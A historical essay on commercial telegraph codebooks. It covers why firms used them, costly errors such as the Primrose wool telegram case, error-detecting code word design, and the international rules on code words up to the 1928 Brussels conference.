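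The book's contents support this. It listed almost no phrases, and it kept many entries that hardly anyone would want to telegraph, such as "xylography" and "nymphomany", because they were useful as disguises. The *annotated directory of scanned telegraphic codes* gives one of Smith's suggested keys, in which one correspondent subtracted 9 from every code number and the other added 15 when replying. Another 1845 codebook, by Henry J. Rogers, had a secret key number and plenty of ready-made sentences, so customers that year could already buy a code for secrecy alone or one that also shortened their messages.

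Robert Slater's *Telegraphic Code* is even clearer evidence. On 1 February 1870 the British government took over the country's telegraphs, and Slater warned that Post Office staff would now read everyone's messages. He thought small towns in particular were full of "prying spirits" who liked to gossip. His customers turned each word into a number and then disguised the number, for instance by adding a secret number or rearranging the digits. This did not compress the messages. There was little money to save anyway, because the new inland rate that began on 5 February worked out at just over a halfpenny a word.

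Slater's code lasted nearly seventy years, until at least 1938, which suggests that there was a market for commercial secrecy, contrary to the conventional view that Bellovin cites. Customers in Japan also worried about the operators, and the National Diet Library attributes the early use of codes there to this worry. It says that codebooks went on public sale only later.

However, the most popular commercial codes were on public sale, so they offered little secrecy. The *Standard Cipher Code* (1906), for American railways, gives its object as "brevity, not secrecy". *The International Telegraph Conference of Brussels and the Problem of Code Language* (1929), an article in an American law journal, names secrecy and economy as the two aims of codes in general but calls economy "paramount" for the businessman.

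The two motives are easiest to tell apart where secrecy cost extra. Bentley mentions firms that had a publisher print a special edition of a public code with different code words, so that other owners of the book could not read their messages. The new code words did not shorten telegrams, so those firms must have been paying for secrecy.

Sales of public codes suggest that most customers did not go so far. By 1948 Mitchel had sold about 40,000 copies of general codes and made private ones for just over 300 large firms. Even a private code is not necessarily evidence of secrecy, since a book written around one firm's business would also have saved it more money. These figures also leave out homemade codes. In the preface to the *ABC Universal Code*, Clauson-Thue complained in 1880 that people were buying a single copy to help them compile their own codes.

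### When a codebook paid for itself

A rough calculation shows how much the tariff mattered. Suppose a firm buys two copies of the ABC Code, one for each end of the line, at 15 shillings each. That is 360 pence. Suppose also that:

- the code halves the number of words, which is what Bentley promised for a later book;
- coding and decoding take half an hour of clerks' time for every ten words of the original message;
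- a clerk costs sixpence an hour, so the work costs 3d for every ten words.

The figures for the clerks are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the address. The number of messages needed to recover the price of the books is then:

360 ÷ (words no longer paid for × price per word − cost of the clerks' time)

Take a message of twenty words at the Atlantic rate of about 1900, when a word cost 12d. The code saves ten words, or 120d, and the clerks cost 6d, which leaves 114d. Dividing 360 by 114 gives 3.2, so the books pay for themselves with the fourth message. Here are the results for three tariffs:

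| Length before coding | Atlantic, 1866 | Atlantic, about 1900 | New Zealand, 1873 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | never | 7th message | never |
| 20 words | never | 4th message | 90th message |
| 40 words | 1st message | 2nd message | 45th message |

(The ABC Code came out too late for the 1866 rate, but a book at any similar price gives the same result.)

A twenty-word telegram was not worth coding in 1866, even though words were at their most expensive, because the minimum charge of $100 covered up to twenty words. A firm that used a code to cut its message from twenty words to ten paid its clerks to do the coding and saved nothing on the telegram. On a forty-word message, the same code saved $100. The minimum charge also gave firms a different reason to use code, since they could fit a much longer message into the twenty words they had paid for.

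According to Bellovin, the meat-packing company Swift told its staff in 1931 to code telegrams of ten words or more. Presumably, coding shorter ones would not have made them cheaper. But Swift also wanted prices and amounts coded in short telegrams, to protect them from transmission errors, so some coding was not meant to save money or keep messages secret.

The cost of clerks' time matters much more on cheap lines than on the Atlantic cable. If a second clerk repeats the work as a check, labour doubles to 6d for every ten words. A firm sending a twenty-word message across the Atlantic still recovers the price of its codebooks the fourth time it sends one. In New Zealand, the same message saves 10d on the telegram but takes 12d of labour, so the firm loses 2d each time. In Britain in 1885, when inland telegrams cost a halfpenny a word, the clerks' work would have cost more than it saved even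 without the second clerk.

Using a code to save money therefore made most sense on long, expensive routes, and Bentley wrote that firms "almost invariably" used one for telegraphing to distant places. By the same calculation, price does not easily explain Slater's success on cheap British lines.

### Why the codes outlived the high rates

Some of the most successful codes appeared after the Atlantic rate had fallen from $5 to 25 cents a word, which suggests that high prices were not the only reason people used codes. Bentley's appeared in 1906, the sixth edition of the ABC Code in 1920 and Mitchel's Acme code in 1923. In his article in the War Department collection, Friedman describes codes growing in both number and size just after the First World War, when international telegraphy was expanding rapidly.

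Codes still saved firms money after the price per word fell, so their continued use counts less against the price explanation than it seems to. At 25 cents a word, a codebook still paid for itself within a few messages. Cheaper words also meant more telegrams, and a firm's incentive to use code depended on its whole bill. A firm that spent £30,000 a year on cables could save a great deal, even if each word cost a twentieth of what it had in 1866. Compilers were also improving their codebooks, partly by using a change in the international rules that let senders join two code words and pay for one.

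Firms also behaved as if the price of code mattered. When governments considered a new tariff for code in the late 1920s, about 500 American firms answered a questionnaire on how it would affect their costs. *The International Telegraph Conference of Brussels and the Problem of Code Language* reports that one version would have cut one firm's costs by 14% and raised another's by 15%. Private customers sent no one to the conference, but the International Chamber of Commerce sent a delegation that opposed any rate cut for plain-language customers at the expense of large code users.

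In 1948 Mitchel was still selling codes at $40 to $75 a copy, and The Saturday Evening Post reported that telegraph companies gave code users a 40% discount. A customer who coded a message paid for fewer words and less for each one. Within about ten years, transatlantic telephone calls and fast airmail had made the codes obsolete.

Neither the telephone nor airmail charged by the word. A caller wouldn't save money by saying KUBIT, Mitchel's code word for "Have lost all my money", because the other person would need longer to look it up than to hear the sentence. The timing of the codes' decline fits the price explanation if businesses used codes because they paid by the word, however high the rate was. The timing doesn't rule out secrecy as the reason for the codes, because airmail letters came in sealed envelopes. But operators could listen to telephone calls, and businesses didn't use their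 codebooks on the telephone.

The tariff probably explains most of merchants' coding on long cable routes, which accounted for most coding by the 1920s. It explains little of the coding by Smith's or Slater's customers, and only part of the coding by banks and governments. No surviving figures compare the coded share of traffic on similar routes with different rates, so a more exact division between price and secrecy would be a guess. A high price alone was not enough to produce a code, even among customers who only wanted a smaller bill. They also needed to send similar messages many times to someone who had the same book.

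## What mistakes did coded telegrams produce?

Two firms using the same codebook correctly could still misunderstand each other, because a single wrong letter often turned one code word into another. Plain English has enough redundancy to survive most such errors. If "I have bought" arrives as "I have boughy", the reader can easily correct it, since "boughy" isn't a word and only "bought" fits. A short code word lacks that redundancy. One wrong letter could turn "bay" into "buy", "day" or "bag", and the reader couldn't tell from the word alone that it had changed.

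The danger grew with the share of possible strings that a compiler used. If every five-letter string had a meaning, each code word would differ by one letter from 125 others (25 alternatives in each of five places). The recipient of a damaged word would always find a wrong meaning for it rather than no meaning at all.

### A wool dealer's telegram

In June 1887, one wrong letter in a coded telegram cost Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, more than $20,000. He sued Western Union, and the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph* (1894) reproduces the telegram both as he wrote it and as it arrived.

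Primrose had sent his agent, William Toland, to Kansas and Colorado to buy 50,000 pounds of wool and then wait for orders. By 12 June Toland had bought that much and stopped. On the 16th Primrose sent him a telegram that mixed ordinary English with a private code the two of them used:

| As sent | As delivered | What Primrose meant |
|---|---|---|
| Despot | Destroy | Yours of the fifteenth received |
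| am exceedingly busy | (unchanged) | am exceedingly busy |
| bay | buy | I have bought |
| all kinds quo | (unchanged) | all kinds, 500,000 pounds |
| perhaps bracken half of it | (unchanged) | perhaps we have sold half of it |
| mince moment | (unchanged) | wire when you do anything; send samples immediately |
| promptly of purchases | promptly of purchase | promptly of purchases |

In the private code, "destroy" acknowledged a message of the 17th instead of the 15th, and "buy" had only its ordinary meaning. Toland therefore took the message as an order to buy 500,000 pounds of wool, when Primrose had reported buying that amount himself. Toland bought about 300,000 pounds, and Primrose lost roughly seven cents a pound.

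The message had travelled most of the way without damage. Western Union's copy at the Brookville, Kansas, relay office still had "despot" and "bay", but the copy at Ellis, the next office, had "destroy" and "buy". In Morse, *a* is a dot and a dash while *u* is two dots and a dash, so one extra dot would turn "bay" into "buy".

The mistake may instead have come from handwriting. At Brookville one operator, Tindall, took the message down by ear, and a colleague then read Tindall's handwriting and sent the message on. A handwritten *a* looks much like a *u*, and the Court could not tell whether the fault lay in the writing, the reading, the sending or the receiving. The *Standard Cipher Code* of 1906 told railway staff to form each *a*, *n* and *u* with care.

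### Why the wrong message made sense

If Primrose had written "I have bought" in full, the same slip would have produced a misspelling. If he had put the whole message into code, Toland would have looked for "buy" in the code, failed to find it and asked for the telegram again. Because Primrose mixed code with plain English, Toland had no reason to look the word up, and an order to buy was just what he was waiting for. "Buy all kinds" is also a normal phrase, while "bay all kinds" is not, so an operator who was listening for sense may have been more likely to write "buy".

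The telegram did contain one warning. It reached Toland on the 16th, and it now began by acknowledging a message of the 17th. The U.S. Supreme Court thought this impossible date could only have put Toland on guard, but Toland went ahead and bought the wool. (The Court had some trouble with the telegram too. In discussing the harmless third error, it wrote that "purchases" had replaced "purchase", which is the wrong way round.)

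More careful compilers tried to choose code words that senders were unlikely to need in their ordinary sense. Bellovin found that the ABC Code's fifth edition of 1901 used MAELSTROM and THEORY as code words, but not PURCHASE or SELL. The *Tourists' Telegraphic Code* of 1900 used SUBWAY, REVOLT and SAVAGERY, though a tourist might have needed any of these words.

Errors also changed the meaning of telegrams in plain language. The Court's opinion describes a landowner who wired a buyer that he would "hold" a tract of land for him. The message arrived with "sold" instead of "hold", the buyer withdrew, and the owner had to sell at a great loss. In another case, a customer asked a broker to sell 100 shares and the broker received an order for 1,000. Readers of plain English have little way to notice a wrong number, or a wrong letter that still leaves a sensible sentence. Codes made such accidents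 more common by using short, arbitrary words for whole statements.

### Who paid for the mistake

The telegram had cost Primrose $1.15. For an extra half of that price, about 58 cents, Western Union would have telegraphed it back to Philadelphia for comparison with the original. The back of the form limited the company's liability for a message not repeated in this way to the price of sending it, even if its staff had been negligent. Another clause excluded all liability for errors in "cipher or obscure messages". Primrose testified that he couldn't remember reading these terms, although he kept a supply of the forms in his office and his telegraph bill that month came to $180.

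The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the terms and found at most ordinary negligence by the operators. It also relied on a rule that applied regardless of the form. Under *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, someone who breaks a contract owes damages only for losses that would ordinarily follow, or that both parties could have foreseen. Western Union's staff knew that Primrose dealt in wool, but they couldn't read his coded message, so they could not foresee a loss on the purchase. The Court quoted an English judge who had refused a firm £150 in lost profits because its coded order was "simple nonsense" to the man who failed to send it. Two justices dissented.

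Primrose's lawyers argued that code made no difference to an operator, who sends any message one letter at a time. The Court answered that someone reading a cipher lacks "the usual assistance of the context" in making out a word. This is right as a general point about redundancy, although in Primrose's case the context probably favoured the wrong word.

The Court was sure that repeating the telegram would have exposed the error. Catching errors was the main benefit of repetition, since the company capped its liability for a repeated message at fifty times the fee, and the cipher clause still applied. The form also offered insurance, at 2% of the amount at risk for distances over 1,000 miles. Insuring $20,000 would have cost Primrose $400 on top of the price of a repeated message.

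### Transmission, encoding and interpretation

A transmission error arises somewhere between the sender's form and the recipient's copy. In Morse, a slight mistake in timing could cause one, because pairs such as BE (–··· ·) and DI (–·· ··) are the same signals with the gap in a different place. Bellovin reproduces an example from William Friedman in which two dots each move into the next letter and turn "baneful" into "dutiful". Teleprinters eliminated these timing mistakes, but operators could still hit an adjacent key or type two letters in the wrong order.

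*Before LOL and BTW, There Were KUBIT and PYTUO*, the Saturday Evening Post's reprint of a 1948 profile of the codebook compiler William Mitchel, describes a costly mistake caused by two swapped letters. A Brazilian castor bean grower wired NFHIU, "Cannot sell", to a merchant in New York. The message arrived as NHFIU, "Sell, if you cannot do better", and the merchant sold.

An encoding error happens before transmission, when the sender's clerk chooses or writes the wrong code word. Sinkov (1934), in *Permutation Tables Involving a Feature of Non-Transposability*, a technical paper for the US War Department, imagines a clerk who means to write BEIBE ("can") but writes BEIEB ("cannot"). Paying the telegraph company to repeat the message would not catch the error, because both offices would have the same wrong word. A one-part book makes the error harder to notice, because its alphabetical order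 puts "can" and "cannot" only three entries apart. The mistaken message is still about the right subject, and the rest of the telegram may offer no clue.

Bentley suspected that the simplest codes produced the most encoding errors, because clerks came to know them well and trusted their memories. He wanted senders to check their coding so thoroughly that a recipient could attribute any mistake to the cable company. Otherwise the recipient had to consider both encoding and transmission errors in every damaged word. This is why a second clerk decoded each outgoing message from scratch.

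The third kind of error needs no wrong letters at all. A New York brokerage firm once received this unsigned radiogram:

ONE LEOPARD AND SEVENTY MONKEYS PERMIT OTHO

The staff tried one codebook after another without success. The market was about to close, and the cashier, afraid of missing a vital trade, passed the message round the office. At last one man recognised it as plain English. His son was arriving from Africa on the steamship *Otho* with a leopard and seventy monkeys and wanted help getting an import permit. The brokers had mistaken plain language for code, the reverse of Toland's error. Bellovin takes the story from a 1935 issue of The New Yorker.

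A recipient could also use the wrong book. Bentley complained that firms mixed words from two codes in one cable, even though the same word might appear in both with different meanings. If that word was also damaged, the clerk had twice as many possible corrections to consider. Bentley recommended converting everything into figures first, with groups from one book starting with low digits and groups from the other starting with high digits.

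### Two letters apart

The most common defence was to require any two code words in the book to differ in at least two places. A single wrong letter then always produces a string that isn't in the book, so the recipient knows there has been a mistake. Bentley promised this difference on his title page, and Sinkov writes that the need for such safeguards was recognized in 1903, when five-letter code words came into use. The Saturday Evening Post credits Mitchel with the idea, but he came too late to have originated it. The rule would not have protected the castor-bean grower, because NFHIU and NHFIU already differ in two places.

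The rule allows at most 26⁴ = 456,976 code words out of the 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible strings of five letters. Two code words with the same first four letters could differ only in the fifth, which the rule forbids, so every code word needs its own first four letters.

A compiler can reach that maximum by using the fifth letter only as a check on the other four. The compiler numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and chooses the fifth so that all five add up to a multiple of 26. B, E, L and L add up to 1 + 4 + 11 + 11 = 27, so the last letter has to be Z, which brings the total to 52. If any one letter of BELLZ changes, the total is no longer a multiple of 26. The rule allows one five-letter string in 26 and rejects the other 11,424,400.

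This protection cost the customer less than it seems to. Four letters would be enough to number 456,976 phrases without protection, but two four-letter code words take up eight letters, and a third would not fit within the ten-letter limit. The telegraph company charged the same for eight letters as for ten, so the customer got the two extra letters free. The compiler's job was harder because the words usually had to be pronounceable too, and, as Bentley pointed out, every further refinement reduced the limited supply of words.

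Some compilers tried to get round the rule. They argued that if five-letter words differed in one letter, the ten-letter words that customers made from them would differ in two. Bentley called this "clearly an error". Two ten-letter words could have the same second half and differ in only one letter.

Codewords that differed in two letters could also be confused in Morse. A badly timed gap turns BELUX into DILUX, or the reverse, so Bentley thought that a good code should not contain both.

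### Repairing a damaged word

With the two-letter rule, a recipient could tell that a word was wrong, but not which letter to change. Without further help, they had to ask for a repeat or guess. Many codebooks therefore included a mutilation table, a chart for finding the possible corrections.

The table that Sinkov prints as his first example has three parts. One part lists the pairs of letters that can begin a code word, and each pair leads to a column. Another lists the pairs that can end one, and each of those leads to a row. The remaining part is a grid of middle letters, and the only middle letter allowed is the one where the column and row cross. Suppose that BEIBE arrives as BEKBE:

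1. The clerk looks for BEKBE in the codebook and doesn't find it.
2. In the table, the column for BE and the row for BE cross at I. If the middle letter is the mistake, the word should be BEIBE.
3. If K is correct, one of the other letters must be wrong. Changing one letter at a time, the clerk finds four more words that the table allows: ZEKBE, BGKBE, BEKDE and BEKBG.
4. The clerk looks up all five and keeps the one that makes sense in the message.

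A table like this always gives five candidates, one for each letter that might be wrong. Bellovin also finds five for ZNBAB, an impossible word in another codebook's chart.

The codebook need not contain all five words. If a compiler used 100,000 of the 456,976 possible words and spread them evenly, a damaged word would have, on average, just under one false candidate as well as the true one. With 30,000 words, about one false candidate would appear for every four damaged words. Bentley advised against paying for a code with a very large number of phrases partly because the extra phrases made damaged words harder to correct.

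A mutilation table was less useful if several letters at the start of the word were wrong. For such cases, some books had a terminal index, which listed the code words by their endings. A clerk who could trust only the final BE could look up the words that ended in BE and see which might fit. Bentley added that customers could use such a list to check whether a compiler had kept the two-letter rule.

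### Check digits

Numbers needed more protection than words because errors in them were harder to spot. A recipient may well notice an absurd sentence, but an order for 9,000 bales looks as sensible as one for 1,000. Swift's rule about coding prices and amounts therefore makes sense, because a well-chosen code word with a wrong letter was easier to recover than a bare figure with a wrong digit.

Codemakers also added letters or digits that the recipient could recalculate. Bentley describes one method for codes made of syllables. His RUCONEJA, which reports a sale of 500 tons for Antwerp, has four syllables and leaves two letters of the ten free. If the 100 possible syllables are numbered alphabetically from BA = 00 to ZU = 99, the check works like this:

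1. Write down the number of each syllable: RU is 69, CO is 08, NE is 51 and JA is 30.
2. Add them up, which gives 158.
3. Drop the hundreds, which leaves 58.
4. Find syllable 58, which is PO, and send RUCONEJAPO.

The recipient repeats the sum. If CO has become CA, which is 05, the total ends in 55 instead of 58, and the check fails. Any other single wrong letter also changes the total.

Bentley thought this method rather extravagant, because it made the message 25% longer. The method also misses some swaps. If the N and the J change places, the word becomes RUCOJENAPO. The new syllables JE and NA are 31 and 50, which add up to 81, as 51 and 30 did, so the check passes and the recipient reads the wrong shipping date and price.

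Users of figure codes had to choose between economy and safety. Bentley noted that several systems on the market squeezed eleven, twelve or even thirteen figures into one ten-letter word. Most had no check, or one that could pass a damaged word as correct. He warned that a firm might use such a system for months before an error got through, so a good record proved very little. The risk of error also depended on the route. The main cables between London and New York were reliable, but a telegram from up-country India might well be damaged on the short land journey before it reached the cable.

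In *Mitchell's Self-Testing Safety Code*, Charles Judge Mitchell (1906) offered a way to check code words for errors without arithmetic. In his sample table, every code word has ten letters, the second is E, the seventh is I and the last is a consonant. Mitchell claimed that tests like these would catch at least half of all possible errors. That seems high, because there are 250 ways to replace one letter in a ten-letter word, and his tests catch only 55 of them, or 22%, if Y counts as a consonant. They do better with dropped or added letters, because the recipient also counts the letters.

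If the sender works out a check letter from the meaning before coding it, the letter can catch the clerk's mistakes as well as the operator's, but working it out gives the clerk another chance to make one. The *Cosmos Trading Code* of 1936 joined three groups of three letters and added a check letter to fill the word. In the copy that Bellovin examined, someone had apparently pasted a correction over part of the book's worked example.

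### The Acme code and swapped letters

None of this dealt properly with swapped letters, which had ruined the castor-bean grower. The Acme code of 1923 offered 100,000 five-letter code words, any two of which differed in at least two letters. Its publishers asserted that swapping two neighbouring letters would never turn one code word into another, and they believed no one had fully achieved this before in a code of that size.

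Jim Reeds, who supplied Bellovin with the data, found only eleven pairs among the 100,000 words that break the promise, including HALAN and HAALN, and EXLAN and EXALN. In every pair, one word ends in LAN and the other in ALN, so they probably all come from a single mistake in constructing the list. Reeds also found eight pairs in Bentley's code that differ in just one letter, such as BEBPY and BEEPY, despite the promise on its title page.

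Even a perfect Acme code would have guarded only against swaps of neighbouring letters. Sinkov wrote that people swapped letters separated by one other letter almost as often, for example by turning ACBDE into BCADE. Compilers had tried to prevent both kinds of swap but had to give up large numbers of code words. Sinkov's solution was a table with 29 characters instead of 26, with the three extra characters used only as blanks. It guards against a swap between any two of the five positions and still leaves 409,711 code words, which is 10.3% fewer than the two-letter rule alone allows but four times as many as the Acme code contained.

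### Redundancy for the owner of the book

Codemakers removed the redundancy of ordinary language to save their customers money, then gave up part of the saving to put some redundancy back. Anyone who reads English, including the telegraph operator, can use the redundancy in an English sentence to correct errors, but correcting a garbled codeword this way requires a mutilation table, and the corrected word is still meaningless without the codebook.

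Crypto Museum's *Peterson International Code* describes a telegram sent from New York to Tel Aviv in June 1948, which the German collector Karsten Hansky obtained in 2017. It mixed plain words with five-letter groups such as BIKUG. Hansky tried four commercial codebooks, including the ABC Code and Bentley's, but none produced an intelligible message. John McVey then identified the code as Peterson's, published in 1929, in which BIKUG means "cable". Peterson's book includes an "Error Detector", a set of three tables for finding damaged groups. Someone with the book could have checked the telegram for wrong letters, but without it Hansky couldn't understand even the correct groups.

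## How did international rules limit code words?

Codemakers could invent any string, but telegraph operators had to send it. From 1865, the governments that employed most of Europe's operators met every few years to agree on which strings to accept and how to charge for them. Their rules limited how long code words could be and which languages they could come from, and later required them to be pronounceable. Codemakers adapted to each new rule, often in ways that cost the telegraph offices money.

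These governments formed the Telegraph Union, which began with twenty European states at a conference in Paris. In most of them the state ran the telegraphs, so the officials who wrote the rules also collected the fees. Private cable companies had less say. ITU's *The International Telegraph Convention of St. Petersburg* (1903), an English edition of the rules, explains that the companies came to the conferences by courtesy and could speak but not vote. (ITU stands for International Telecommunication Union, the name the Union took in the 1930s.)

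The United States never signed the telegraph rules, because its telegraphs belonged to private companies. American cable companies still followed most of the rules for messages going abroad, since foreign offices would otherwise have refused them. An American merchant therefore had to learn two systems. The address and signature were free on a telegram within the country, but the merchant paid for every word of both on a cablegram.

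### From fifteen letters to ten

The early conferences barely distinguished code from ordinary language. William Friedman, who wrote an official history of the rules, writes in his article in the War Department collection that the Union didn't define even plain language until 1872. Nearly all code words were dictionary words with new meanings, and offices charged for them like any other words of up to 15 letters (or, at one time, seven syllables). Only groups of figures counted as cipher, and offices counted every five figures as one word.

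Senders could take code words from any of the fifty or more languages the Union allowed. This gave codemakers an enormous supply, but operators had to send words in languages they had never learned. Friedman says the rule led to delays, errors and abuse of the tariff.

The Union responded by allowing fewer words to be used as code words. In 1875 it reduced their maximum length to ten letters, and in 1879 a conference in London confined them to eight languages. In the preface to the 1881 printing of the *ABC Universal Code*, Clauson-Thue writes that he had thoroughly revised the book in view of the conference's altered rules, presumably these. The book's first page contains English, Spanish and French words, and all three languages were among the eight.

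Latin was also allowed. According to Bentley, a compiler called Verini gave the root and the ending of a Latin word separate meanings. To give an invented example, *port-* might stand for "we have sold" and *-abam* for "shipment in May". *Portabam* ("I was carrying") would then report both, and a different ending would change the month. Roots and endings could also have two meanings each, so one genuine Latin word could carry three or four pieces of information.

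Other compilers ran out of genuine words. An undated preface quoted in *telegraphic codes and message practice* introduces a book with over 40,000 code words. The compiler had to avoid words that customers used in their own trade and words that differed from another by a single letter. The telegraph companies had also recently barred compound words and words of more than ten letters. *Webster's Unabridged* did not have enough words left, so the compiler added made-up words and many that looked like "badly misspelt dictionary words". Customers were to use them exactly as printed.

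### A list of permitted words

A clerk still had to decide whether a strange string was a real word. The permitted languages included words such as the Dutch AANGEHAARD and AANGELIJKT, which meant nothing to an operator who knew no Dutch. Between 1885 and 1903, four conferences tried to solve this problem with an official list of code words that everyone would have to use.

The Union's office in Berne published the first list in 1894 as the *Official Vocabulary for Telegrams in Preconcerted Language*. It numbered the words from 000000, *Aabam*, to 213949, *Zythogala*, according to *telegraphic codes and message practice*. A later edition filled four volumes, and Bentley said it contained more than a million and a quarter words. He complained that many were defective or broke the ten-letter limit.

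The conferences never managed to make the list compulsory, because the big users of the telegraph opposed it. Friedman thought a standard set of words might have saved those users some trouble, but he believed they had a stronger, unstated reason to object, which was that they had found a way to send two code words for the price of one.

The method started with a codebook that numbered its phrases from 00001 to 99999. Suppose a sender wanted phrases 17529 and 43012. As figures, these would cost two words. The sender instead put the ten figures together, divided them into pairs and replaced each pair with two letters:

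| Figures | 17 | 52 | 94 | 30 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | AF | LO | ZU | CO | RE |

AFLOZUCORE is not a word in any language, but a clerk could not easily be sure of that and might charge for it as one word. Some users similarly combined three or more code words into one.

These artificial words broke the rules, but the companies were competing for customers and tolerated them. Operators tolerated them too, because they found AFLOZUCORE easier to send than AANGEHAARD. Customers also found artificial words easier to correct when a letter was wrong. A compulsory list would therefore have taken away words that both operators and customers preferred.

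Even the official list helped codemakers fit more into a word. Its words were numbered, so a user could look up a number from a codebook and send the matching word instead. Codemakers sold tables, slide rules, wheels and machines for this, called "condensers". The 1894 list had a word for every five-figure number, but this saved little because offices already accepted five figures as one word. The million-word edition could cover every six-figure number, which reduced the bill by a sixth.

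But the code word AFLOZUCORE represented ten digits. If the Union had made its list compulsory, a firm using that method would have had to send and pay for five words where it had been paying for three.

Some users adopted the official words voluntarily. In 1911, long after the Union had stopped trying to make its list compulsory, New Zealand's government issued a new code that took nearly 70,000 code words directly from the list, according to *telegraphic codes and message practice*. These words were long and had several syllables, so they had more redundancy than the five-letter words that were replacing them in business codes.

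### Any word that someone could pronounce

In 1903 another conference in London allowed the artificial words. From July 1904, a code word could be real or invented as long as people could pronounce its syllables in German, English, Spanish, French, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese or Latin. The limit stayed at ten letters. The previous rules had defined each code word as having "an intrinsic sense". The conference removed that phrase, which ITU's edition prints in a footnote with other deleted text.

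The French and German delegations wanted to leave the question to the next conference, and the cable companies agreed to the new rule only after much argument. Its supporters admitted that its test was somewhat vague and expected offices to apply it liberally, but they were confident that it would at least keep out strings like "xtphg", which were hard to transmit.

The conference still allowed groups such as "xtphg". It adopted a British proposal, which France opposed, to accept groups of letters as cipher and charge for them at five letters to the word. The pronunciation test therefore determined the price. Ten letters were charged as one word if the clerk thought them pronounceable and as two if not, so senders had good reason to dispute the clerk's judgment.

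Codemakers had an even better reason to use shorter code words, because the rule did not stop a sender from joining two pronounceable five-letter words and paying for one ten-letter word. Friedman could not tell whether the delegates had noticed this, but codemakers soon did, and the idea "spread like wildfire".

The rule also changed what the codebooks contained. Bentley writes that compilers used to fill their books with long stock sentences because each entry used up a whole chargeable word. Once an entry took only half a word, they could list short phrases and let the sender build sentences from them. Bentley dates the first code of this kind to the end of 1906, the year his own appeared.

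The first five-letter codes had about 30,000 words, such as FORAB, LUFFA and FREAN, which an English speaker can pronounce without much trouble. Later ones had 60,000, then 70,000 or more, and their code words got worse. A calculation shows why. Suppose a compiler kept to the rule that any two code words must differ in at least two letters. With 20 consonants and five vowels, the easiest words to say are those that alternate between the two:

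- Words like BABAB, which begin with a consonant, have 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 × 20 = 200,000 possible forms. No two words in the book can share their first four letters, so at most 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 10,000 of these are usable.
- Words like ABABA have 5 × 20 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 50,000 possible forms. No two can match in every letter except the second, so at most 5 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 2,500 are usable.

That makes 12,500 words, less than half of what even the early codes needed. Compilers had to use awkward clusters of letters for the rest, and these became more awkward as the books grew. By the 1920s operators were receiving EYYHOGORGT, BEEUHDWEWF and ZAQROUARSC. Friedman remarked that trained linguists couldn't dispute that these were pronounceable under the rule, so a telegraph clerk was unlikely to manage it.

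### Letter and spirit at Lisbon

The next conference, at Lisbon in 1908, debated whether the joined words were legal. Opponents of the practice stressed that the delegates of 1903 had never meant to allow two code words to be sent as one. Defenders replied that the joined words might not fit the spirit of the rule but certainly fitted its letter, and that it was unfortunate the rule hadn't been more specific. According to Friedman, the conference was powerless to change the practice.

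It confirmed the 1903 rule, tried to define code words more precisely, and set up a committee to inspect codes. If the committee approved a book's code words, it gave the owner a certificate that the words met the regulations. Clerks would then have had less need to judge each word by ear.

Friedman thought that the committee had no practical effect, and the words went on getting stranger. But certificates had some value to the people who sold codes. Bentley writes that the committee stopped working after the First World War, so a new code had no way to get approval. Any government or cable company could then reject a word that others accepted, which gave an undeserved advantage to codes that already had certificates. A customer whose code had no certificate might have to pay double for a challenged word.

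The war also delayed the next conference from 1915 to 1925. In the meantime, international traffic and the codes grew quickly, and clerks had to judge many more words with much less help.

### A plan to charge by five letters

When the delegates finally met, in Paris in 1925, they could not agree on a new rule, so they appointed a committee to study the problem. The committee met in August 1926 in Cortina d'Ampezzo, Italy. The Belgian authorities and the Amsterdam telegraph office had supplied long lists of the strings people were handing in.

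The chairman told the committee that clerks could not apply the pronunciation rule because they did not know the languages involved. *The International Telegraph Conference of Brussels and the Problem of Code Language* reports that he described customers who managed "with facial contortions" to pronounce words with four or five consonants in a row, and who wasted much time arguing with the clerks.

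Most of the committee wanted to stop regulating how code words sounded. Under their plan, a code word could be any string of up to five letters. Joining two code words would then save nothing, and clerks would only have to count letters. The British members objected and proposed their own plan.

The majority's plan would have doubled the bill for a message of ten-letter words unless the price per word also fell. The committee considered charging 50, 60, 70 or 75% of the old rate for each five-letter word but couldn't settle on a figure. Friedman writes that nobody wanted to increase the telegraph offices' income, but every version seemed to raise costs for businesses and lower them for private customers.

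At 57% of the old rate, the 500 or so firms in the American survey would have paid an average of 1.69% less, and at 58% they would have paid 0.04% more. So they would have broken even at just under 58%, not at 50%. This is probably because telegrams also had an address, whose words did not divide in two, so the plan did not double the whole bill. If a message had two words of address and five ten-letter code words, and the new rate applied to all of them, the count would rise from 7 words to 12, and the sender would break even at 7/12 of the old rate, or about 58%.

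The committee hoped that a radio conference in Washington would adopt its plan in 1927, but the conference decided it had no authority over telegraph codes. It recommended moving the next telegraph conference from 1930 to 1928, with code language as the only subject.

### Two tariffs at Brussels

The conference met in Brussels in September 1928. It seemed deadlocked for half its duration, then gave customers a choice between two systems. Category A kept the ten-letter word but replaced the pronunciation test with a count of vowels. Category B was close to what the Cortina committee had wanted. ITU's *International Telegraph Conferences (Brussels, 1928)* records that the delegates signed a protocol on code language, which changed the regulations but not the Union's treaty.

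| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest code word | 10 letters | 5 letters |
| Vowels needed | 1 in a word of 5 letters, 2 in a word of 6 to 8, 3 in a word of 9 or 10 | none |
| Rate per word | full | two-thirds, or three-quarters within the European system |
| Minimum charge | none | 4 words |
| Plain words mixed with code | counted at 10 letters to the word | counted at 5 letters to the word |
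| Figures mixed with code | allowed, at 5 to the word | only in genuine commercial marks |

(The European system covered Europe, Algeria and some other territories. Nearly all telegrams from the United States to other countries fell outside it.)

In Category A, the vowels also had to be spread out. A ten-letter word needed at least one vowel in one half and at least two in the other, and Y counted as a vowel. A clerk could check this without knowing any foreign languages.

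But the test was easy to pass. EYYHOGORGT has five vowels, and BEEUHDWEWF and ZAQROUARSC have four each, so Friedman's three outlandish examples could no longer be disputed. Even "xtphg" would pass as a five-letter word if its last letter were an A. Most of the main delegations believed that vowels made code messages easier to handle and more accurate. Friedman asked what they had gained by requiring three vowels in a ten-letter word when the average word already had 4.322.

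He also calculated that the new rule would allow larger codes. A compiler could now find 150,480 five-letter words that differed from each other in at least two letters and had at least two vowels each, so that any two could be joined. The biggest codes at the time had about 100,000 words, and the Cortina committee considered more than half of those hard to pronounce or doubtful.

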